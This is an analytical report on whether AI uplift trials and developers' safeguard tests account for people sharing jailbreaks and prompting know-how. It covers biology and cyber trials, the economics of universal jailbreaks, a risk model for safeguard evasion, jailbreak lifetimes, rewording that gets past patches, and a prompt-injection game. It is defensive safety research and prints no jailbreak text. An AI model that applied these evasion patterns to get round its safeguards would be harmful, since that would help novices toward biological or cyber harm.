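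Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at the research non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks. Three of these (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed a core workflow that stood in for building a virus from scratch.

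Four of the 77 people with models completed the core workflow (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but successes were so rare that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have greatly lowered or raised the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

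The separate tasks are more informative because more people completed them. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 69% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. The success rates were 18% and 12% for producing the virus, and 16% and 18% for assembling DNA. People with models also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish it. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Novices working alone with mid-2025 models therefore probably get a small benefit and are unlikely to get a very large one.

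### What the laboratory rules excluded

Participants could read discussion forums, question-and-answer sites and social media, but they could not post, comment or vote. The researchers blocked chat servers, messaging apps and email, and banned asking for outside help in any other way. They also told participants not to study the tasks between sessions.

Under these rules, a participant with a model could look up prompting advice that a stranger had posted the year before, but if the model's instructions failed, the participant couldn't describe the failure to anyone and ask what to try next. Old posts were also no help with new models. Participants got access to GPT-5 on the day of its release, 15 days before the trial ended, when hardly anyone had had time to learn how to use it well.

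Both groups in the trial received four hours of training on how to write prompts, work with images and documents, and guard against a model's false statements. The training deliberately left out examples from the study's tasks, so participants started with general advice but none from people who had tried the same tasks with the same models. A community working on one kind of problem could build up that sort of advice over several weeks.

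Some prompting know-how may have passed between participants anyway. The two groups worked in separate spaces, but people in the same group could have seen one another at work for eight weeks. Hong and colleagues describe participants as working independently, and don't report measuring what they learned from one another. If participants did learn this way, the trial's results already include the effects of a little sharing.

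Jailbreaks would probably have made little difference. With the safety classifiers off, the only safeguard left was the models' own training to refuse, which the harmless tasks were unlikely to trigger. If sharing know-how would have helped these participants, it would mostly have been by getting them better answers.

### How well the laboratory participants used the models

Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but over the eight weeks some used almost no tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes) and one used 1.4 million. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why models that beat experts on biology tests helped so little in the laboratory. The tests may overstate how useful a model is to an untrained person, or the trial may understate what a more proficient novice could do. They say both could be true and that their results cannot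 distinguish between them. They suggest giving participants more training in future trials.

Among participants with access to models, those who reported more experience with AI before the trial were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Their odds of success were slightly lower, though the difference could easily be chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that participants mainly lacked practice with AI, because it comes from one task and from people's own accounts of their experience. Someone who has spent a year using a chatbot for essays may also have learned nothing that helps in a laboratory.

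Advice is more likely to have helped with assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong information. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but they were no better at requesting the right ones.

A community member might have shared a way to make the models check their own suggestions, which would have helped only the group with model access. Or someone might have posted the correct list of materials, which would have helped both groups and would not necessarily have increased uplift.

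The trial's figures also limit how much a technique for this one task could have achieved. Suppose a way of using the models had let everyone in that group assemble the DNA, the hardest step. Only 18% of them succeeded at producing the virus, so at most 18% could have completed the core workflow, unless the time they saved also helped them with the virus. That would be more than three times the 5.2% who did complete it, but other steps would still have stopped most people.

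Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while participants without models came to think models would have helped them more. Disappointed users have a reason to look for advice on a forum, but they also have a reason to stop using the model, and they might advise others to stop too.

### Biology problems at a computer

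Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, found much more uplift. Their participants worked entirely at a computer on eight sets of biosecurity problems. They could switch between several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They had up to an hour and a half for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

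The headline figure of 4.16 for novices with models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of answers that were correct. Accuracy was just over 17% with models and about 5% without, a ratio of roughly three and a half, which is still a large effect. On a virology troubleshooting test, participants scored 28% with models and 5% without.

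Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, supplied the answers for six of the eight problem sets. Over two months, they alternated between working with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did the long computer-based tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. The participants were novices in biology, but some in both groups had previously worked on testing language models or writing prompts.

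Alternating lets each of the ten people serve as their own control, but it also allows spillover within one person. Someone might learn some biology from a model on Monday and use it without the model on Tuesday, which would make the measured uplift too small.

Zhang and colleagues describe no rule against participants talking to one another, though they barred the experts who provided a comparison score from asking colleagues for help. Most of the people answering written questions were staff who worked in person, so they could have compared notes over two months. These participants had agreed not to share the questions outside the study, but they could still have told a co-worker which model they preferred. Nobody measured such conversations, so it is not safe to treat this as a trial of fully isolated users.

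Models made no clear difference on the longest task, a virology problem, where participants with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that the problem was based on. They suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find the key source. If they are right, communities could also reduce the uplift from models, because members often point one another to the right source. However, only 15 people attempted this task, and there was no comparison group without the paper.

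### Why the models did better alone

On most of the problem sets where Zhang and colleagues could make the comparison, the best model working alone scored higher than people using models. On a test of molecular biology techniques, people with models scored 25.3% and the best model alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical questions about biology research, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%.

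The researchers gave the models these question sets without worked examples. More skilled prompting might have produced higher scores, so the true elicitation gap was probably larger than the 24 and 18 percentage points in these figures.

Participants could have closed much of the gap by pasting in each question and copying the answer. They commonly asked for a direct answer, but they also checked the models' responses, and in about half of cases they wrote that they were unsure which model to believe. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people often relied on the models too little. They report that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

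A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly, and a novice overrules it 40% of the time without being able to tell good answers from bad ones. When the novice overrules it, the replacement answer is right only 5% of the time. The novice's score is then

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%

which is 18 points below the model's own score. The novice has access to everything the model can do on these questions and loses a third of it by second-guessing.

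Part of the gap also comes from the choice of model. Participants did not know in advance which model would be best at each kind of question. On a test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3%, about the same as the average model working alone (41.1%). Someone who always picked the best model could have scored higher without any clever prompting.

The results do not show that a community would close the gap, although both problems look easy for one to solve. "Use this model for that kind of question" and "trust it more than you want to" are short pieces of advice that anyone can follow.

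A community might instead advise its members to distrust the model, as crime-forum members did when they warned one another about coding assistants' mistakes. That is sensible advice for writing software. But in the example above, a novice who followed it and overruled the model 60% of the time would score 23% instead of 32%. A novice who overruled it only 10% of the time would score 45.5%. Whether sharing advice helps depends on which advice members adopt, and they need some way of seeing who was right. The questions in this trial had known answers, but people on a forum usually have no answer key.

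Another possibility is that the gap has little to do with working alone. Some participants already had experience with prompting, and all of them could have tried copying the models' answers on their own. They may have kept checking and overruling the models because people do that when they are responsible for an answer, and advice from others might not change that. If a developer or a helpful programmer built a tool that passed each question straight to the best model, the gap would shrink without any exchange among users.

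These tests also used questions written by an expert, who had already worked out what to ask and included the details a model would need. Harmful projects rarely come with such questions. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it. Closing the gap on a written test would not necessarily improve either skill.

People using models can also do better than the models alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, participants with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. This suggests that working back and forth with several models can improve answers, but the trial used only 18 of these questions, with one participant for each, and a few participants came across questions from the set online.

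### What participants said about safeguards

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty getting risky information despite safeguards. That figure is the share of participants whose notes, written after each task and sorted into categories by a language model, gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. The researchers did not ask participants how hard the safeguards were to overcome, so the figure is weaker evidence that novices do not need anyone else's jailbreaks than a survey answer would be.

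Silence in the notes is some evidence, since the instructions invited participants to describe times when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, but it is weaker evidence than an answer to a direct question. The percentages for participants with models all correspond to whole numbers out of 77, but the trial had only 57 people. The researchers may have counted some people more than once, for example once for each problem set. The same analysis applied the label "LLM refusal" to notes from 25% of participants with models and 22% of those without. The label can't be an accurate count of refusals, because participants without models had no model to refuse them.

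Even if very few participants had trouble with safeguards, someone plainly trying to cause harm might. Many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory problems, which a model may answer without objection. Two of the four models the researchers ran on the long virology task refused most or all of the prompts, but a participant who met such a refusal could try another model. So the figure probably reflects harmless-looking questions and a choice of models as much as weak safeguards. It gives little idea of how much a shared jailbreak would help someone whose requests a model usually refuses.

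### Practice cyberattacks

The AI Security Institute commissioned Aguirre and colleagues, of RAND, to test whether AI helps less skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three practice attacks, each a chain of steps. Half of the participants had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences could be due to chance.

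AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think the models gave novices basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. A good community can give a beginner the same things. If the group without AI could have asked for help on a hacking forum, they might have got started too, and the measured uplift might have been smaller. Sharing know-how might have had a different effect on the later steps, where AI, as participants used it, helped less.

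Refusals hindered participants more often than in the biology trials. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. That is a fifth of everyone with AI, or about 16 people. A reliable jailbreak from a forum would have saved them some time. It could not have helped the half who were never refused, and most of them failed the harder attacks too, since nearly everyone did. These figures don't show how many of the other half would have succeeded if the models had answered at once.

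Aguirre and colleagues do not say in their summary of the trial whether participants could compare notes or were taught to prompt. Both affect how to interpret the 18-point figure. If participants worked alone and untrained, sharing might have raised their results. If they had help with prompting, a community had less to add.

### What newer models did with the same challenges

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting a model carry out tasks on a computer. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software, using two models from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved every challenge in less than an hour, at a total cost of under $20. Human participants in the original trial had eight hours and the help of a chatbot, and almost never solved the harder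 challenges.

The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck. So a better model, better software around the model, or both closed a large gap within months without any community. Sperisen and colleagues report results only for the newer models, so it is not clear how much each contributed. If the 2025 models would also have done well with such software, "use an agent, not a chatbot" would have been a very valuable tip for the participants in the first trial. Otherwise, no tip could have made up the difference.

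Community know-how may matter less when models improve this fast, because a novice who waits for the next model can get more from a plain request than a skilled user gets from the old one. But some users may already know how to get more out of the current model than others, and a few months' lead could be enough to do damage before defenders catch up. The RAND results do not show how large such a lead usually is.

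The single-user trials do show that some tests have become too easy to detect any benefit from sharing techniques. When a plain prompt solves every challenge, people who share techniques can't do better than people who don't. A new trial of sharing would need harder challenges, and Sperisen and colleagues recommend including defenders who try to stop the attack. Users might well benefit from one another's experience when looking for ways around a defender who reacts.

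Nobody has yet shown a comparable jump among novices in a laboratory, where a person still has to do the physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still cites the trials by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues as its evidence on novices. Participants in both biology trials and in the original RAND trial mainly used models from 2025, so the results are out of date as estimates of what AI can do for a novice now, and probably too low. It is harder to say how the effect of isolation has changed. Newer models may need less skilful prompting, which would leave less for users to teach one another, but they also work with more tools, which users can help one another set up. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that software built around a model can make it more capable and can provide help that the model by itself would restrict.

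### What would settle whether isolation matters

The missing study would compare people who work alone with a model to people who have the same model and can exchange advice about it. It would also make the same comparison among people without a model.

Suppose people working alone had the success rates from the laboratory trial, about 5% with models and 7% without. If letting them share what they learned raised these rates to 20% and 8%, models would provide 12 points of uplift that the single-user trial could not measure. If both rates rose to 20%, people would be more dangerous in groups, but not because of AI. If neither rate changed much in a trial large enough to detect a change, keeping participants apart would have made little difference to the results.

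When success is rare, a trial needs many participants to detect a difference between groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 5% and 10%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group. In the laboratory trial, 77 people had access to models. Researchers would need even larger groups if people who share advice tend to succeed or fail together.

The computer-based tests would be cheaper to start with, since Zhang and colleagues have already measured how the models do alone. On the molecular biology test, people with models scored 25% and the best model alone scored 49%. Researchers could repeat the test with the same models and new questions, and let some participants exchange advice for a few weeks beforehand. If both groups still scored about 25%, isolation would not explain the gap. If those who exchanged advice reached 49% while the others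 stayed near 25%, the exchange would have taught them to get what a plain prompt already provides. A score well above 49% would be the most worrying result, because it would mean the group had found ways of using the models that tests of the models alone or of isolated novices would miss.

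## Whether developers' safeguard tests allow for sharing

Trials with novices measure what people can do with a model's answers. A developer that already assumes its model could help novices also needs to know how hard those answers are to get while the safeguards are on. Developers mostly have skilled red-teamers test this. Because novices can copy prompts from forums, the test is reassuring only if the red team is as likely to find a working prompt as all the people who might post one.

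### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

In an earlier report on its safeguards, Anthropic says it offers substantial rewards to people who report universal jailbreaks. Someone working alone often has little use for one. Suppose a harmful project needs answers to eight questions. A skilled person can get past the safeguards for any one question in ten hours, or can spend 200 hours finding a jailbreak that works for every question. Working through the eight questions one at a time would take only 80 hours. The universal jailbreak saves time only for someone with more than 20 questions.

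A universal jailbreak can save time overall when other people can use it. If 50 people with different projects each take their eight questions one at a time, they spend 4,000 hours in total. If one of them spends 200 hours on a universal jailbreak and the other 49 each need an hour to find and paste it, the total is 249 hours. Testers whom a developer pays only for individual answers would have no more reason than the lone attacker to look for a universal jailbreak, so they could miss the kind most worth sharing.

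A jailbreak can be worth posting even if it isn't fully universal, a term Clymer and colleagues reserve for jailbreaks that get the same response as unrestricted access would. A jailbreak that works on only one subject, or gets answers half as useful, would still save a novice a lot of time. The test Clymer and colleagues propose can detect such partial successes because it grades each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer).

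People can also share answers instead of techniques. Eight people with the same project could take one question each and pool the answers, with ten hours of work each. A search for universal jailbreaks would miss this, because none of them has found one. But pooling answers requires accomplices who trust one another, whereas a universal jailbreak can come from a stranger who means no harm.

### Whether a developer can outdo a crowd

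In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, there were hundreds of participants, and the company had only moderate confidence that it would succeed.

In October, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The comparison covered 24 pairs, each combining one of eight questions with one of three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission on 23 pairs and matched it on the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

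This result is strong evidence that a developer's own testing need not fall short of a crowd's. Anthropic compared the system with the best submission on each pair rather than the average one, and the best submission is what matters if anyone can copy it. The result is also much more direct evidence than the argument that a well-funded team should be able to match a forum.

However, a bounty differs from a forum because participants who hope to earn a reward for a jailbreak have a reason to hide it from the others. If most of them did, the system withstood several hundred separate searches, and a community whose members improve on one another's near misses might do better. The comparison also covered only one kind of safeguard and one subject.

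The comparison has a further problem if the developer wants to fix weaknesses as well as measure them. If the participants found ten separate weaknesses and the system found one that was worse than any of them, the system would rank higher, but fixing that one weakness might leave the other ten open. Anthropic also judged the system's findings more substantial taken together, which partly addresses this problem, although the company was judging its own work.

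A dozen testers with inside information may well learn faster than a thousand forum members without it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave government red-teamers in the United States and Britain direct access to classifier scores, so they could see how close an attempt had come to succeeding and adjust the next one. The company also kept in daily contact with them during critical phases. Forum members usually see only whether the model answered.

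### What official and company documents assume

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends that, if a model can help people make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer argue convincingly that access to it does not make a lone user or a fairly small team much more dangerous. If a model could help create novel weapons, the argument should also cover well-resourced teams, such as a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.

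These categories describe who would carry out an attack, not how much help they would get from strangers. A novice who uses a good forum still counts as an individual user, but is much more capable than one without that help. Anthropic does allow for such help elsewhere in the policy. It recommends safeguards that are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking", and safeguards that a new forum post defeated every week would not meet that standard. It also plans to keep assessing jailbreaks through red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence, and it declines to guarantee success against attackers who continually adapt. Anthropic therefore seems to treat sharing more as something to watch for after release than as something to estimate beforehand.

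*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its *Preparedness Framework*, so the April 2025 version may not be a good guide to the company's future tests. OpenAI's system cards (the safety documents it publishes with new models) give some idea of what it tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreak tests and tests that run over several turns of conversation.

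A static test uses prompts the tester chose in advance. If these include jailbreaks that people have already posted, the test is useful for checking what a novice could copy on release day. It can't include jailbreaks that users will post the following month. A test with several turns is closer to what happens when a person keeps trying, but it still represents one person's conversation with the model unless the tester starts from what other people have learned.

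In October 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out that a model's risk can change because third parties may find new ways to draw out its capabilities or get around its safeguards, and users may then get more from it. The institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* later set out a five-step plan for testing safeguards. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, follow that plan in their safety case.

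The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a safety chapter that, according to the European Commission, applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter asks these companies to match the elicitation ability of the people likely to misuse a model. How hard that is depends on who the company expects to misuse the model. A company that pictures a novice working alone in a chat window could match that person in an afternoon. But if likely misusers read forums, the company has to match the best advice they could find and follow there. That includes advice on getting better answers, which no jailbreak test would measure.

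### From testers' hours to expected harm

Most of these documents let the developer decide what a red-team result implies about risk. Clymer and colleagues describe the steps from that result to a risk estimate in enough detail to show where sharing matters. They consider a novice who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The hypothetical developer first asks experts to write a set of requests that such a person would need to make, or safer stand-ins for them. Red-teamers then try to get the guarded model to fulfil as many as they can. Each red-teamer's results form a curve relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

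During this test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned their accounts and adds time to their scores. It leaves the accounts open because constant bans would make the results erratic. A separate team works out how much time to add by looking for ways to get new accounts despite identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them to estimate how long an attacker would need for any number of requests.

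To turn time into risk, the developer needs to know how long attackers are prepared to keep going. Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected yearly harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how attempts are spread over different lengths of time, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. Safeguards enter through p(t), because they make the same progress take longer. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for one with the guarded model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

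The earlier example of a novice who needs 200 requests can show how sharing changes this estimate. The project takes 20 days with an unguarded model. Safeguards add 60 days for someone working alone, but only one day for someone who uses a jailbreak from a forum. Suppose 100 people attempt the project each year. Half are willing to work for up to 18 days before giving up, 40 for up to 30 days, and ten for up to 100 days. One in ten of those who finish causes harm. Without any model, the project would take 120 days, so nobody would finish.

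| Situation | Days needed | People who finish | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Unguarded model | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| Guarded model, everyone works alone | 80 | 10 | 1 |
| Guarded model, everyone uses a posted jailbreak | 21 | 50 | 5 |

The safeguards prevent four of the five successes if attackers work alone, but none if they all use the posted jailbreak. If a share s of the attackers use it, the expected number of successes is 1 + 4s. That number would exceed a developer's limit of two a year if more than a quarter of the attackers used the jailbreak.

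Sharing also changes which red-teamer's result matters. Suppose 19 of a developer's 20 red-teamers need 60 days to get past the safeguards, and the other finds a universal jailbreak in five. If attackers have the same mix of ability and work alone, five of the 100 will need only 25 days for the whole project. Half of those five will keep going long enough to finish, as will a tenth of the other 95. That makes 12 people who finish and 1.2 expected successes, so the exceptional red-teamer barely changes the estimate. If an attacker with the same ability posts the jailbreak and everyone uses it, the expected number of successes is 5. A developer could calculate both figures from the same test.

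Clymer and colleagues require red-teamers to be more competent, on average, than individual novices. This is the right requirement for attackers who work alone, but it is not enough when attackers share prompting know-how. A red team of 20 is likely to contain fewer exceptional people than a forum of 10,000, unless the developer has chosen the team very well.

The test is somewhat conservative. Red-teamers can start with whichever requests look easiest, and they learn whether each answer is correct, while a real novice might waste weeks on a wrong one. The estimated delay is therefore shorter than most novices working alone would face. But it is still too long for a novice who copies someone else's jailbreak, which takes one day whether working alone would take 60 days or 90.

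Clymer and colleagues' method can take account of sharing. They want red-teamers to have the same access to posted jailbreaks as attackers do, and once a working jailbreak is on a forum, the red-teamers' times should fall along with everyone else's. But before release, hardly anyone outside the company has had a chance to attack the new model, so there is little to copy except techniques that worked on older ones. The estimate the developer uses to decide on the release is therefore closest to the third row of the table, and it may move towards the fourth only once the model is in use.

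One suggestion from Clymer and colleagues comes close to including sharing in the test. When a red-teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several variations of it and gives each to a different red-teamer. This is meant to give a steadier measure of how well the developer's repairs work when jailbreaks are rare. The same exercise could show how quickly people can use a jailbreak they did not find, particularly if some of them were novices.

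### Watching and repairing after release

If sharing shows up only after release, developers can watch for it and repair their safeguards quickly. The hypothetical developer in the safety case updates its model and filters every 24 hours, using jailbreaks that its classifiers detect, people report online, or bounty participants submit. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

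How quickly the developer has to act depends on how much access an attacker needs. Suppose, in the example, that the 60 days of evasion are spread evenly over the 200 requests, so that someone working alone makes one successful request every 0.4 days. An attacker starts on the day a jailbreak appears, takes a day to find it, and then makes ten requests a day until the developer fixes it L days later. The attacker finishes the rest at the slower pace. The whole project takes

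1 + L + 0.4 × (200 − 10L) = 81 − 3L

days. With a fix after one day it takes 78 days, so the post has hardly helped. With a fix after 17 days it takes exactly 30, and the 40 people who are willing to spend 30 days can now finish. A developer who needs 16 days keeps them out, and one who takes the full month that Clymer and colleagues allow in their example does not. They chose the month arbitrarily and say that it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

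The 16-day limit includes the time taken to notice the jailbreak and to fix it, and it holds only if no replacement appears. If two jailbreaks in the same month lasted nine days each and each took a day to find, the project would be shortened to 28 days.

Companies report looking for jailbreaks outside their own systems. Anthropic pays other firms to monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login details, and has prepared several ways of responding quickly. This lets it respond sooner to anything posted where these firms can see it. A small private group may be able to use a jailbreak for longer, though fewer people benefit from it.

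Anthropic also looks for misuse in its own traffic. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the company had described cases it found between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, its systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research meant to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic published some of the prompts and urged competitors to look for similar abuse, so developers can also learn from one another's experience. The cases show that monitoring catches some serious attempts. But Anthropic chose them because they were notable and novel, so they can't be used to estimate the share of attempts that monitoring misses or how often a jailbreak from a forum gets through.

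Filters also have to be switched on for the people who might misuse the model. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's admission, in its August risk report, that the filters had been off for contractors' exchanges with its models over 11 months. The gap involved contractors, not the general public, and is not evidence that any of them did harm. It does show that a weakness can last far longer than a month if nobody tests for it. A bounty for getting past the filters would not have found this gap, because the filters were not running on the contractors' chats.

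OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a set of defences that includes monitoring, safeguards that block requests, and a process for responding to incidents. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release give an idea of how quickly a developer can repair a safeguard. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests with different safeguards switched on. An early version without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although earlier models had refused in similar conditions. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the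 test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so this weakness alone would not have let users get those answers from the finished product.

A week is much shorter than the 16 days in the example, but SecureBio was working directly with OpenAI and told it exactly what was wrong. When a jailbreak spreads among users, the developer first has to learn that it exists, then find a fix that also stops reworded versions without blocking too many legitimate requests.

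The same release suggests that developers can't treat old fixes as permanent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the models' refusals after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance", and adds that this only partly solved the problem. If a new model resists jailbreaks less well than its predecessor, techniques that users had given up on may start to work again. Members of a forum that keeps its old posts can try those techniques on release day, and a developer can test them before then.

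## How techniques build up, spread and stop working

Forum members may copy a jailbreak, improve on it, or repeat what others have already tried. A forum where most posts are repetition can have as many posts as one where members build on each other's finds, so the number of posts is a poor guide to how much a community adds to misuse.

### The first year of shared jailbreaks

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023, roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks aimed at models that are now several generations old, so the collection is better evidence of how people share prompts than of how well jailbreaks work today.

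The 131 "jailbreak communities" that Shen and colleagues report are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. The researchers scored each pair of prompts by how many single-character edits would turn one into the other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to sort the linked prompts into clusters. If two strangers pasted the same text, their prompts would fall into one cluster, and prompts from a single close-knit chat server could fall into a dozen. The figure therefore doesn't show how many groups were working on jailbreaks, or whether the people behind a cluster had learned from one another.

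The clusters give some idea of how far a text spread. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters involved two user accounts and two sources, and lasted 42 days. The larger ones averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. New jailbreaks usually appeared first on forums or chat servers, then about 23 days later on websites that collect prompts. From September 2023, those websites supplied at least three-quarters of the jailbreaks each month, so people could find them without joining any discussion.

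Shen and colleagues suggest that the most widely copied prompts were the ones that worked, but their tests support this only weakly. They tried jailbreaks on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, using questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted. Prompts from the 11 largest clusters got an answer 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a random sample of 129 prompts from the other clusters. The large clusters did have a higher share of very effective prompts, with 27% of those tested working more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of the sample. But the latest clusters were not necessarily more effective than older ones, though they should have been if users were steadily building on what had worked.

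### How long a shared jailbreak worked

Shen and colleagues write that the earliest of five highly effective jailbreaks had "persisted online for over 240 days". That figure measures how long people could find the text, not how long it worked. Texts can stay online long after they stop working, and some never had much effect. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested instructions that people had planted in web pages to hijack any AI model that read them. Only five of 800 trials on closed models succeeded. Planted instructions differ from jailbreaks that users share, but this result shows why the age of a text is a bad measure of its usefulness.

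A better measure comes from testing the same jailbreaks on successive versions of a model. Shen and colleagues did this with three versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with an average jailbreak from a large cluster | Answered with the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

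By November, the average jailbreak was four times worse than no jailbreak. The new version refused even simple arithmetic when the prompt included an old jailbreak, and Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard. A newcomer who pasted in a famous old jailbreak that December would probably have got fewer answers than someone who asked without one.

The averages include subjects such as political lobbying, where the model usually answered even without a jailbreak. For questions about illegal activity, the March version answered 5% of the time without a jailbreak and 52% with an average one, a much larger increase than the averages in the table show.

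A jailbreak that worked in March could therefore have lasted about eight months, until the November version replaced earlier ones. Nobody tested the jailbreaks between those versions, and one update seems to have stopped most of them from working at once. From late 2024, members of crime forums were reporting that jailbreaks lasted a week or less. Test results and forum complaints are hard to compare, but they suggest that jailbreaks for leading models had become much shorter-lived.

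The November update missed some techniques. Three jailbreaks from the smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time, perhaps because too few people had used them for OpenAI to notice. Small automated wording changes also raised the success rate of the best prompt from the large clusters from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. So the update had blocked particular texts more thoroughly than the ideas behind them. It hindered people who could only paste existing prompts, but those who could reword a prompt, or knew where to find a reworded one, might have lost very little.

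Readers also need a way to tell which prompts still work. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) simulated this choice using votes from a website where people rated jailbreaks in 2023. In the simulation, a novice picks a prompt in proportion to its total votes, and an experienced user picks in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. Suppose an old jailbreak has 900 votes but stopped working last month and gets no new ones, while a new jailbreak that works has 100 votes and is gaining 20 a day. The novice picks the old one nine times in ten, and the experienced user always picks the new one. The researchers assumed that people choose in these ways and did not observe them doing so, but this is a plausible account of how a forum could help its regulars much more than its visitors.

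### A game that recorded every attack

Forum posts rarely reveal who learned a technique from whom. In *What Victims Take Away*, Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu studied this using the records of an online game, Tensor Trust. Each player guards a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model, and other players try to break in by sending that model a text. An attack succeeds if the model replies with the words that open the account, and the attacker then takes 5% or 10% of the balance. Players can read the full text of every attack on their own account, along with the model's reply and the result, but the game does not show them the texts of attacks on anyone else.

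The records cover 563,349 attacks from June 2023 to February 2024. About 148,000 of these were tests that players ran on their own defences or in a practice area. Attacks on other players came from 3,244 people and succeeded 7.9% of the time.

Chen and colleagues tested whether players learn from the attacks they receive by comparing texts instead of people. Each time a player received a text for the first time, the researchers drew up to five others that had gone to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours, but that the player had never used and did not receive in the following two weeks. They then checked which of these texts, including the one received, the player sent to somebody else within a week. Comparing players who received an attack with players who did not would have been misleading, because active players both receive and make more attacks, and so would seem to be learning even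 if they never read anything. Since the researchers compared texts for the same player at the same moment, the player's general level of activity can't explain the difference.

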